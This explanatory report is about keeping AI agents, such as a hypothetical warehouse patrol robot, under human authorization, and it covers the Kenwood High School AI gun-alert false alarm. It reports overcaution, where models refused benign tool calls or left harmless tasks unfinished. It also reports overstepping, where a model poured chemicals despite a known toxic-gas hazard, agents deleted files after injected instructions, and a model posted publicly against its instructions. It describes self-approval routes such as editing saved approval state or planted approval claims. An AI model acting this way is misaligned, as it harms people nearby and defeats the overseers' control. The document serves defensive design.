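In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. Across all settings, the models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognized that mixing two chemicals would release a toxic gas, decided to pour anyway and planned to mention the gas in its final report. An output guardrail would have no reason to block that report,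 because the warning was accurate.

### Whether better training would close the gap

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that the gap exists because safety training mostly rewards good text, while a model may choose tools through a partly separate internal process. If they are right, developers could train models on their actions as well.

Alt's results are the best support for this idea. The increase in unsafe actions came entirely from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% in chat to 80% in the simulator. The three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase, so controlling a robot does not always make a model less safe.

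Direct training on a robot's task can also work. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a robot-control model on a physical arm, with 100 trials per condition. After training on safe tasks only, the model completed 39.6% of the hazardous instructions. After training that included refusals, it completed 0.4%, while its success on safe tasks stayed about the same (47.4%, compared with 46.0% after safe-only training).

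Nawal and colleagues found that training on written refusals alone had mixed results. In three models, it reduced tool calls on harmful requests by 20 to 62 percentage points while preserving nearly all legitimate calls. Two other models stopped calling the tool even for benign requests. These results are preliminary because the researchers trained each model only once.

A model that behaves well in one robot test may not do so in another. GPT-6 Astra took few unsafe actions in Alt's simulator, but like every model Sun and colleagues tested, it refused less often when it controlled a robot. Alt's models used ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", while most of the robot trials by Sun and colleagues required the model to specify the gripper's position. That may explain part of the difference in results, but neither study tested it.

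The safer models in Alt's study had other weaknesses. The two GPT models left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the robot step by step. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original hazardous instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step episodes, but it complied in another 54 after the operator insisted. Across all the models, most reversals followed a reassurance that added no information about the hazard.

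Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training cannot make actions safe. They cite a model that developers had trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In one set of attacks, it carried out an unauthorized account deletion 78% of the time, while the version without this training refused. The attacks lacked the words that the trained model had learned to associate with danger.

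The results from *HazardArena* and from Alt's closed models are evidence against such a broad claim, at least when the model can recognize the hazard from the instruction or the scene. Li and Zhao have a stronger case about authority, because training can teach a model that locking someone in is dangerous but not whether the supervisor agreed to it tonight.

### Whether one classifier could judge both

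A single classifier could process the camera image, the report and the tool call together. Unlike a text filter, it could detect a refusal that appears alongside a call to lock the gate. It would have to run before the application executes the call, and developer tools differ in where they run each check.

General-purpose guardrails may not be good enough for this job. *RoboSafe* (2025), a study of guardrails for AI agents in physical settings, adapted GuardAgent to such tasks. GuardAgent averaged only 33% on a measure of how well it refused hazardous instructions. A classifier built for the warehouse might do much better, but it would still need information on what each person there is entitled to do.

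The harm in a piece of text depends on the text itself, so a classifier can learn to recognize it from examples. For an action *a*, Li and Zhao write auth(*a*) for the authority that the action uses and *A* for the authority that the user has granted. The action is acceptable only if auth(*a*) lies within *A*. If the supervisor has only given the robot permission to greet people, "greet person" lies within *A* and "lock gate 4" does not, even though the words "lock gate 4" would be the same if she had allowed it.

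*Owner-Harm* (2026) makes the same point with the example of an AI agent forwarding an email to an outside address. Whether the action is harmful depends on whether the owner trusts that address. A classifier that is given only the action, without the owner's permissions and trusted contacts, will therefore miss some harmful cases.

Giving the classifier those permissions would supply the information it lacked, but the list itself would determine whether an action was authorized. Ordinary code can compare "lock gate 4" with that list exactly, whereas a classifier may misread it. A classifier may also accept a false approval. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) includes forged approvals among the conditions that can lead an AI agent to exceed its authority. If the classifier accepts the sentence "the supervisor has approved this" as proof, anyone who can put that sentence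 into its input can open or lock the gate.

Li and Zhao would instead put the check outside the model, where it can permit an action, narrow it or refer it to a person. They would also remove safety training against malicious instructions, because the outside check would provide the guarantee. That goes too far for a patrol robot, because the supervisor has fewer bad proposals to reject if the model makes fewer of them. A classifier that spots contradictions can warn her about the ones that remain.

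### Guardrails that correct an action

Blocking an action isn't always safe. A car heading for an obstacle will hit it if a guardrail blocks every steering command. Pandya, Bland and colleagues therefore built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2026).

Their method starts with a *failure margin*, a number that measures how far a situation is from failure. In the driving test, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The guardrail then estimates the best result still possible:

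safety value = the largest achievable value of the smallest future margin

Suppose that with the best available steering, the closest the car would come to any obstacle is 0.4 meters. The safety value is then 0.4. If every possible maneuver ends in a collision, the value is negative. The guardrail estimates this value for each action the main model proposes. It allows the action if the value is positive, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

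The researchers trained a small language model to do this and tested it in simulation. In the driving test, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs when the guardrail steered, compared with 85.2% for a reference version that knew the car's exact position. A guardrail that could only stop the car did not help it reach its goal more often. That version had the lowest failure rate only because the simulation ended when the guardrail intervened.

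A shopping test shows why the guardrail has to look several steps ahead. An AI agent had to reduce a cart worth $469.89 to no more than $50 by removing at most five items. An unguarded model removed some cheap items first and ended at $118.98, while the guardrail reached $40.94. The guardrail succeeded 87.5% of the time over eight starting carts, but GPT-4o did equally well without the special training.

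Text can also cause physical harm when someone acts on it. In another test, the AI system produced only text, giving spoken-style advice to a simulated driver. The guardrail raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2% for a driver with no special instructions.

The method needs a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to it. Engineers can define failure as a collision, but it would be much harder to simulate everything that might follow from locking a gate on an unconscious stranger.

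Correction can also create a new action that the supervisor has not approved, as when the guardrail replaces "lock gate 4" with "follow the person". On a patrol robot, the guardrail should choose replacements only from actions she has already permitted, such as slowing down or moving back, and send her anything else as a new proposal.

### Why a perfect judge of harm cannot give permission

Even a perfectly accurate harm classifier cannot determine whether a robot has permission to act. Suppose the supervisor approves locking gate 4 on Monday night but not on Tuesday night, and the person, the image, the tool call and the consequences are the same both times. The classifier must give the same result on both nights because the harm is the same, but the robot has permission only on Monday. A physical safety check would also give the same result both times.

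One could count the lack of approval itself as a harm. The classifier would then need input showing whether the supervisor had approved the action, and that could come only from her or from a record of her decision.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* treats an action outside the agent's authority as a violation whether or not it causes direct harm. Such violations can happen without an attacker. The study lists causes such as instructions with unclear scope, conflicting permissions, and approved procedures that take more steps than a shortcut. At the warehouse, for example, "secure the area" might or might not include locking gate 4.

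If a perfect classifier could guarantee that an action was harmless, there might be little point in asking permission each time the robot did something minor. The supervisor could instead allow it to greet anyone it meets during her shift. The robot would still be relying on her permission, which she gave in advance.

The objection is weaker for locking the gate, which might stop a thief from leaving but might also delay an ambulance. People can agree on both risks and still disagree about which matters more. The warehouse gives that decision to a particular person, who is accountable for it.

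The supervisor's approval doesn't make the action harmless either, so a classifier that detects danger remains useful after she has decided. Alt proposes rules about who may override a robot's warning and what the override must contain, such as an explicit acknowledgment of the specific hazard. Before the robot could lock gate 4, the supervisor would have to confirm that she knows a possibly injured person is lying beside it.

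## Why human approval does not replace rules on descriptions

Rules for the robot's reports are needed even when the supervisor has to approve every important action, because people read those reports and can act on them without the robot. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Software that had no means of sending the police flagged a student's bag of chips as a possible gun. Police officers arrived and pointed their guns at the student, although school safety staff had already rejected the alert.

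### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's schools have used Omnilert's gun-detection software since 2023. It searches images from thousands of school cameras for people and the objects around them. The Baltimore Banner reported that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the Kenwood image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it to the district.

The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. This review is in effect an authorization gate for calling the police. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The update gives these times for the evening:

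| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, he calls the local precinct. |
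| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was waiting with three friends after football practice. Officers handcuffed him, searched him and found only the chip bag. All four students sued in November 2026. They allege in their complaint that officers ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. No court has ruled on these claims, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

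### How the alert got around the review

A report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, quoted at length in The Baltimore Banner, found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds.

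The students' lawyers claim instead in their complaint that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If she never saw the cancellation, a clearer display might have stopped her. If she saw it and disagreed, the district needed a rule about who could reverse the safety staff's decision. In either case, the cancellation did not control what the police did.

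The police department had received the information too. One of the three people who canceled the alert was a police sergeant, and the complaint states that everyone who received the original alert automatically got a cancellation notice. But according to the complaint, the principal made her report separately, by taking a screenshot of the student and sending it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. A screenshot does not update when someone cancels the alert.

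The principal's doubt also disappeared before officers arrived. She wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by the technology site Ars Technica. The officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Careful wording in a description therefore offers limited protection if people pass the description on in their own words.

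Inadequate training may have contributed. District staff told the investigators that administrators were trained in person before the system went live, but the investigators could not confirm this because they received no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. Better training might have led the principal to call the safety office first, but her screenshot would still not have shown the cancellation.

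Kenwood had fixed cameras and no robot, but a report from the warehouse's patrol robot could bring the police in the same way. If the robot reports a possible knife and proposes calling the police, the supervisor can reject the proposal, but a guard who saw the same report can still call them from his own phone. Armed officers would then be on their way to gate 4, even though the authorization gate worked correctly and the robot's executor made no call.

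A single case can't show how often this happens. The district's staff have received thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that police also searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert warning in November 2025 and found no threat. Nothing indicates, however, that anyone had canceled that alert first.

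### Disagreement over the cause and over bias

Omnilert and the inspector general explain the false alarm differently. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the object still looked like a gun to most people. The inspector general's report attributes the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. It describes an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips.

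The official explanations overlap on how Allen held the object, and an alert could include that detail. With "Unidentified item in hand near hip, possibly a gun," a reviewer would know what to check instead of having only the conclusion "possible gun." But the rules for the warehouse robot would also allow "possibly a gun," so better wording alone might not have kept the police away from Kenwood.

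The alert also had a confidence rating of 90%, according to the complaint. Fewer than one alert in a hundred across the district required the police, but a reader could take the rating to mean a 90% chance that the student had a gun. A system should show such a score only if its developers have checked how often alerts with that score are correct.

WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes the inspector general's figure as more than 99% false positives. False positives are not quite the same as alerts that needed no police response. If the software flagged the pistol on a school resource officer's belt, for example, the alert would be correct but nobody would need to call the police.

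The inspector general found that the software showed no bias, reasoning that it looks only at a moving object and does not consider race or gender. Allen and his three friends are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes racial bias played a part. Software that does not consider race could still produce more false alarms for one group, for example if it handled dark skin poorly in dim light. Investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups under similar conditions to rule this out.

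Davis also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. Testing the software cannot show this, because the question is about her decision. If prejudice affects how a person interprets an ambiguous alert, the outcome will be biased even with an unbiased detector.

### Who sees an alert and how they learn of a cancellation

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. The number matters because each additional recipient is another person who might overlook a cancellation and call the police. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation, the chance that at least one does is about 3% with three recipients and about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵) with 15. Not everyone who overlooks a cancellation will call the police.

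Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that principals are not security experts. After his team has reviewed an alert, he can still send a principal the picture and ask who the student is. Stoddard also said that the district had had no false positives, but that is his own account of a smaller district. Limiting who receives alerts can only keep the detector's mistakes from spreading, not make it more accurate.

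Frequent alerts can also make people ignore the real ones. Investigators of the shooting at Robb Elementary School in Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people, found that frequent notifications had made staff less sensitive to alerts (Bruggeman, 2022, *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*). The school's system sent notices about emergencies and police activity and did not detect weapons in camera images, so it is only partly comparable to Omnilert.

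A warning can protect people in danger without accusing anyone. The argument for telling more people is that a real gun leaves little time. Omnilert maintains that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* notes that the company's system failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. A message such as "Stay away from the west entrance until further notice" protects people without a picture of a student or the word "gun". In the warehouse, the robot could send "Keep clear of gate 4" to everyone on the night shift and the full description only to the supervisor.

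Everyone who receives a description needs to see whether a person has reviewed it. The review status should be part of the image and stay visible when someone zooms in. At 7:04 the Kenwood image could have carried the words "Not reviewed. Do not call police on this alert alone". From 7:06 the same link could have opened to "Canceled. No weapon found", with the image shown only after another click. The inspector general recommended the Omnilert app over text messages so that everyone would view alerts in the same format. A screenshot taken before the status changed would still show the old one, so the image should also include the time and an alert number that anyone can look up.

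Sending a cancellation does not ensure that anyone reads it. The software can record who has opened the alert, require each person to confirm seeing the cancellation, and have someone phone those who don't respond. It cannot do this for people who received a forwarded screenshot, because it has no record of them. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general warned in a report that the school system also loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

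The last check therefore has to happen where the call arrives. A police dispatcher who hears about a camera alert could ask for its number and look up its status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, the dispatcher would have seen that the alert had been cancelled more than ten minutes earlier. The district and the police would need to agree on the procedure in advance, and the dispatcher would need access to the alert system at night as well as during school hours.

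The district told administrators to contact its central safety or schools directors if they have concerns about an alert. This closes off one informal route to the police. But no employer should forbid all direct calls, since a principal who sees a student with a gun has to be able to call the police immediately. The rule can require callers to say whether they saw the weapon themselves or learned of it from an alert. Otherwise, a dispatcher may treat the principal's call as independent confirmation when it is based on the same mistaken image.

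Omnilert now argues that a canceled alert must stay canceled. Its software alone cannot guarantee that, because people can forward an alert outside the system. The district confirmed to TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

### Harm from a stored description

A description can also hurt someone later, even if nobody acts on it at the time. Suppose the model's original report on gate 4, "He came here to steal from the trailers", goes into the warehouse's files under the person's badge number. The supervisor rejects every proposal, and the person, a driver who had fainted, goes home. A month later, a manager who is deciding which drivers to keep searches the files and finds an apparent theft attempt. The authorization gate could not have prevented this, because reading a file is not one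 of the robot's actions.

The supervisor's rejection does not correct the file either. She may have believed that the driver was a thief but refused to call the police because she planned to send a guard. A later reader can't tell from "proposal rejected" whether she thought the description was false or the response was too strong.

Old descriptions can also influence new proposals. If the robot's software looks up earlier reports when it recognizes a badge number, the word "steal" may lead it to propose following the driver on his next visit. The supervisor on duty that night might see a pattern in the two reports, although the second depends on the first.

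The students at Kenwood said there were rumors at school that they had been carrying weapons. This is their own account, and the rumors followed a very public police search, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the alert from that of the arrest. Still, the case shows that canceling an alert does not necessarily clear the person it described.

For these reasons, the output guardrail has to check a description before the system stores it, not just before the supervisor reads it. When someone finds an error later, the correction should reach every copy. Deleting the original everywhere would make it harder to investigate what went wrong, so the warehouse could keep one copy of the original in a restricted file for investigators and show only the corrected version in ordinary searches.

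### How misleading descriptions make approvers miss more errors

The supervisor also uses the description as evidence when she decides whether to approve a proposal, so a misleading description makes the authorization gate less reliable.

If a robot makes 50 wrong proposals, and approvers miss 20% of them when its descriptions are accurate but 60% when they are misleading, then approvers let through 10 wrong proposals in the first case and 30 in the second. A supervisor who reads "Metal object, possibly a knife" might open the camera image before she calls the police, but she might not if she reads "He is armed".

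| Wrong proposals with misleading descriptions | Wrong proposals with accurate descriptions | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 × 0.6 = 30 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2 = 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |

If all 50 descriptions mislead, approvers approve 30 wrong proposals. If applying the text rules corrects half of the descriptions, they approve 20, even though they are no more skilled or careful than before. If *m* is the share of wrong proposals that have misleading descriptions, approvers approve 10 + 20*m* wrong proposals.

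The text rules leave half of the 50 wrong proposals with misleading descriptions. The other 25 have corrected descriptions but still go to the approver, who misses 20% of wrong proposals when the text is accurate and so approves 5 of them. Misleading text raises that rate to 60%, so 15 of the remaining 25 also get through. A designer who assumed that the two controls fail independently would multiply 50% by 20% and expect only 10%, or 5 of the 50, to get through. That calculation is wrong because it treats a corrected description as a blocked proposal and applies the 20% rate to proposals with misleading descriptions.

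The robot's descriptions are also likely to mislead more often when its proposals are wrong than in its reports in general. If the model mistakes a tape dispenser for a knife, the same mistake can produce both the sentence "He is armed" and the proposal to call the police. An operator therefore has to measure *m* on the proposals that turned out to be wrong. If 2% of all reports mislead, *m* is probably higher than 0.02.

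A supervisor who can look at the image and ignore the text can still make the wrong decision. At Kenwood, three officials reached the right answer from the images, but Omnilert's monitoring team looked at an image and verified the alert, and the principal enlarged one and still reported it. The case doesn't establish whether the word "gun" influenced the team or the principal, because nobody tested how they would have judged the same image without it.

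The percentages in the example are invented, and an operator would have to measure the real ones with its own approvers. The table also counts only wrong proposals, so it leaves out cases where a filter deletes a useful fact and the supervisor then rejects a proposal she should have approved.

Even with 50 accurate descriptions, approvers in the example would approve 10 wrong proposals. Better descriptions can reduce the number of mistakes, but they cannot serve as authorization.

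## Building an approval step the system cannot pass alone

An approver can stop a wrong proposal only if the robot has to wait for her answer and cannot supply the answer itself. The authorization gate has to guarantee both. The gate can be a small program that records each proposal and allows only certain changes to the record.

### The states of a proposal

Suppose the patrol robot's model proposes locking gate 4 at 02:17, while a person is lying beside it and the door of trailer 7 is open. From then on, the proposal is in one of seven states: proposed, pending, approved, rejected, expired, executing or completed. The table lists every change of state that the approval step allows.

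| Change of state | Who may cause it | What the gate records |
|---|---|---|
| New → proposed | The model, through a tool call | Proposal number, action ("lock gate"), detail ("gate 4"), time, link to the image |
| Proposed → pending | The gate, if the action is on the site's list | Who received the request, deadline for an answer |
| Proposed → rejected | The gate, if the action is not on the list | The rule that excluded it |
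| Pending → approved | A logged-in person with the right to approve this action | The person's identity, the time, the details on the screen, when the approval ends |
| Pending → rejected | The same person | Identity, time, any reason given |
| Pending → expired | The gate's clock | The deadline, and that nobody answered |
| Approved → expired | The gate's clock, if the executor has not started | When the unused approval ended |
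| Approved → executing | The executor | Start time, approval number |
| Executing → completed | The executor | End time, and whether the bolt is locked, unlocked or in an unknown position |

The model appears only in the first row, so no series of tool calls can take a proposal from "proposed" to "approved". A proposal that is "rejected", "expired" or "completed" stays that way. To try again to lock the gate after a rejection, the model has to make a new proposal, and the supervisor can see that it repeats the earlier request.

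"Completed" means only that the attempt is over. The gate may still be unlocked because the bolt jammed, or its state may be unknown because the radio link failed before the sensor sent its reading. *Agenra* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' tool calls before they run, counts an attempt that passes the check against the agent's quota even if nobody knows the outcome. The same rule at gate 4 would stop the executor from reusing an approval when the first command seems to have failed.

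The pseudocode below outlines, in near-English, how the approval gate would handle the request. The model starts the process by calling `propose("lock gate", "gate 4")`.

```
propose(action, details):          # the model can call only this
    p = new proposal, state PROPOSED
    if action is not on the site's list:
        set p to REJECTED and stop
    set p to PENDING, with a deadline
    show p on the supervisor's approval screen

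decide(p, answer):                 # the approval screen calls this
    person = whoever is logged in
    require: p is PENDING and its deadline has not passed
    require: person may approve p.action
    record person, answer and time
    set p to APPROVED, with an end time, or to REJECTED

execute(p):                        # the executor calls this
    in one step:
        require: p is APPROVED and its end time has not passed
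        set p to EXECUTING
    if the physical safety check passes:
        send p.action and p.details to the lock
    record the bolt sensor's reading
    set p to COMPLETED

every second:
    set overdue PENDING and APPROVED proposals to EXPIRED
```

If a `require` condition is false, or the gate cannot check it, the function stops and logs a refusal. The gate therefore *fails closed*, meaning it refuses the action when a check is unavailable or no answer arrives. The term is confusing when the gate controls a lock, because a refusal leaves the bolt where it is, even if it is open.

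Checking that a proposal is approved and changing its state need to happen in one step. Otherwise, if two copies of the same request arrived together, both could pass the check before the state changed, and the executor would send the command twice. A second command might do nothing to a bolt that is already closed, but a robot with permission to drive forward two meters would drive four.

The outline leaves out how the gate ties an approval to exact details, what happens if conditions change, and how an approver withdraws consent while equipment is moving.

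### What makes the gate binding

These states control the lock only if the model has no other way to reach it. The rules that ensure this come from 1970s research on shared computers.

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer, but any of them might write a program to take control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of authorized uses. The mechanism that does the checking must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

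Anderson shows how a commercial system of the time failed these requirements. The hardware of a Honeywell computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not always run. The hardware suspended it for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

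A language model would be a poor choice of gate because nobody can test its response to every possible input. A table of states is much easier to test. Seven states allow 42 possible changes from one state to another, and the gate permits eight of them (creating a proposal is not a change between states). A tester can attempt each of the other 34 and confirm that the gate blocks it.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out general principles for designing such protections. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. *Separation of privilege* means that a mechanism needs two keys to open, like a bank safe-deposit box. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so that a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it.

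Anderson also presents permissions as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. A matrix for gate 4 could look like this:

| | Proposals | Approval records | Lock on gate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Create and read | Read | No access |
| **Supervisor, through the approval screen** | Read | Create | No access |
| **Executor** | Read | Read and mark as used | Send commands |

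Locking the gate takes both an approval record, which only the supervisor can create, and the lock's *credential*, a secret key or password that only the executor holds. These are the two keys that separation of privilege requires. The supervisor doesn't need the credential, so someone who steals her login can approve pending proposals but cannot send commands directly to the lock.

The matrix has to describe what the model can do, not just which tools the developer meant it to use. If the model can run code on the robot's computer, and the lock's credential is in a file on that computer, the model has access to the lock. The same problem arises if the approval records are in a database the model can edit. The executor and the approval records should therefore be on a separate computer, or at least under accounts that the model's software cannot use.

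Complete mediation applies to every route the AI system could use to send a command. The lock on gate 4 might also respond to the manufacturer's phone app, a nightly schedule and a technician's maintenance tool. Each of these routes must either go through the approval step or be inaccessible to the model.

The robot could also keep people in by parking across the gate instead of locking it. A system that checks only lock commands would allow this. The executor also controls the wheels, so it can require approval before the robot stops in front of an exit, but someone has to think of that rule. As *Agenra* acknowledges, a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from its policy.

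The approval also has to come through a channel that establishes who sent it. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish *authenticating* people (verifying their identity) from *authorizing* them (granting them access). A chat message that reads "This is the shift supervisor, lock gate 4" does neither, and neither does a sign with those words held up to the robot's camera, although a vision-language model may treat the sign as an instruction. The approval step should take the approver's identity from her login and ignore any claim of approval in text that the model reads.

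*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested this on AI agents that manage files. A model cannot verify a claim of authority in its memory from the content alone, so the researchers put the check in a reference monitor outside the model. The monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. In 1,350 trials, no agent removed a file outside its permitted scope. The researchers note that because the checks follow fixed rules, these results show that the code works as designed but do not measure how well it would withstand other attacks. The tests ran in a software sandbox, without physical equipment.

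In 31 of 42 trials of another kind, the agent deleted files that a valid permission did cover. The warehouse would have a similar weakness. If an attacker tricks the model into proposing the lock and the supervisor approves it, the request passes every check.

### OpenAI's approval cycle

Developers don't have to write the whole approval process themselves, because companies such as OpenAI publish code that pauses an AI agent for approval. Their examples involve software tasks, but a developer could put the same pause before a command to a lock.

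OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a cycle of four steps:

1. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool.
2. It returns the interruptions to the application, along with a saved state.
3. The application approves or rejects each pending call.
4. The application resumes the same run from the saved state.

This provides the pending, approved and rejected states. The application has to add a check of the approver's identity and a time limit.

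In the guide's sample code, a customer support agent tries to cancel order 123. The program loops through the interruptions, prints "Approval required" for each one and approves it on the next line without asking anyone. This is enough to demonstrate the commands, but a developer who copied it for gate 4 would have a log of approvals that no person had given. OpenAI's definition of human review allows "a person or policy" to decide, so the pause becomes human approval only if the application makes a person decide.

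A second guide, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, has a sample that does ask someone. It displays the agent's name, the tool and the details, then waits for an answer. It treats "y" or "yes" as approval and any other answer as a rejection. The sample doesn't check who is at the keyboard, so the warehouse would still need a login.

Several features in this guide could weaken the gate on a patrol robot:

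- For some types of tool, a developer can write code that approves or rejects calls immediately, without a pause.
- An approval normally covers one call, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, but an "always approve" setting extends it to the same tool for the rest of the run. If the supervisor used this setting for gate 4, the robot could then lock gate 5 without asking.
- When an agent operates a computer screen, one approval can cover a series of actions, such as moving the pointer and clicking. An approval screen that displays only the first action would hide the others.
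- The saved state includes the approvals, and the sample writes it to an ordinary file. A model with a tool that can edit this file might be able to approve its own call.

The "always approve" setting conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice that designers be skeptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The person's authority may have changed since then. The situation around a patrol robot may also have changed if, for instance, an ambulance crew is now on its way to gate 5.

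### Three approval patterns from AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing business, documents three ways to pause an agent. They differ in who carries out the action after the pause, which determines where the lock's credential has to be.

*User confirmation* is the simplest pattern. AWS recommends it as protection against malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. According to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, the agent returns the name and details of the function it would call, and the user confirms or denies it. The application then sends the answer back as one field in a message. A badly written application could fill in "CONFIRM" itself, so this pattern has the same weakness as OpenAI's loop.

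AWS's *Return control to the agent developer* describes *return of control*, in which the application carries out the action itself, as with an ordinary tool call, and sends back the result with the request's unique number. This suits the warehouse better than user confirmation because the executor can keep the lock's credential, so the agent never needs it.

Return of control also lets a person edit the request before it runs, so the edited version has to be checked too. In AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an employee with five days of leave requests three, and the agent checks the balance. If the employee then changes the request to 100 days, the application has to check the new number. Similarly, if the supervisor changes "gate 4" to "gate 5" on her screen, the system must run its checks again for gate 5, and the approval record must contain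 the version she approved.

Both patterns work best when the person using the application is also the approver. On night patrol, the robot may be talking to a stranger while the supervisor sits in the guard room. When the reviewer is a separate person, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a *callback*, in which the workflow issues a *task token*, a string that identifies the waiting task, and pauses. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with her decision. The approval application holds the credentials for this step, and the reviewer only uses its screen.

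AWS advises developers to log the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the action, the decision and any escalation. If nobody answers in time, the workflow should use a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. According to AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat*, a timeout leaves a "TaskTimedOut" entry in the workflow's history, which could serve as the record of an expired proposal.

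The sample in AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* falls short of this advice. It emails the reviewer one link to approve and another to reject, and the workflow has an hour to finish. The links work without a login because the task token is part of the web address. Anyone who receives a forwarded copy of the email can approve the action. An email scanner that opens links to check for malware can also approve it, without any human involvement. The workflow records the owner of the configured email address as the approver, regardless of who or what opened the link.

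The token in this sample is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder is authorized but cannot prove who the holder is. For gate 4, the link should therefore lead to a login page, and the approval record should name the person who logged in.

### Where automatic checks run

OpenAI's software also has automatic guardrails, but according to OpenAI's guide, they don't cover every action. *Input guardrails* check the incoming request, but only for the first agent in a chain. *Output guardrails* run only for the agent that produces the final output. *Tool guardrails* check the details or results of a tool call, but only for the function tools the developer has attached them to.

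Suppose the patrol robot uses three agents. The first takes instructions from the guard room, the second operates gates and the third writes the report. The input guardrail checks the instruction "patrol aisle 6", and the output guardrail checks the finished report. Neither checks the call to lock gate 4, because the second agent makes it. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that carries out the action. OpenAI's approval pause already works this way, since it also stops tool calls from agents deeper in the workflow.

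An input guardrail can run before the main agent starts or at the same time. Running them together saves time, but the agent may already have begun work when the guardrail finds a problem. That may be acceptable for a draft report, but a check on a lock command has to finish before the executor sends the command.

Even a tool guardrail protects only the tool that has it. If a developer later adds a tool called "secure area" that locks several gates, the new tool has no guardrail until someone attaches one. The final check should be in the executor, which both tools need to move a bolt.

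### Asking the model to ask first

A developer could also write "Ask the supervisor before you lock a gate" in the system prompt. This takes a minute and may work most of the time, but the model can fail to follow it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

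Even a model that asks for approval has to interpret the answer. If the supervisor says "Fine, go ahead" about greeting the person, the model might apply her answer to the lock as well. With a gate, her answer changes the state of one numbered proposal, and the model's interpretation has no effect on the lock. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* also found that defenses that rely on the prompt worked differently from model to model and that attackers could bypass them.

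The instruction may still be worth including, as long as the approval step does not depend on it. If the developer deletes the instruction, the robot may propose locking gates more often, but it should still be unable to lock one without approval.

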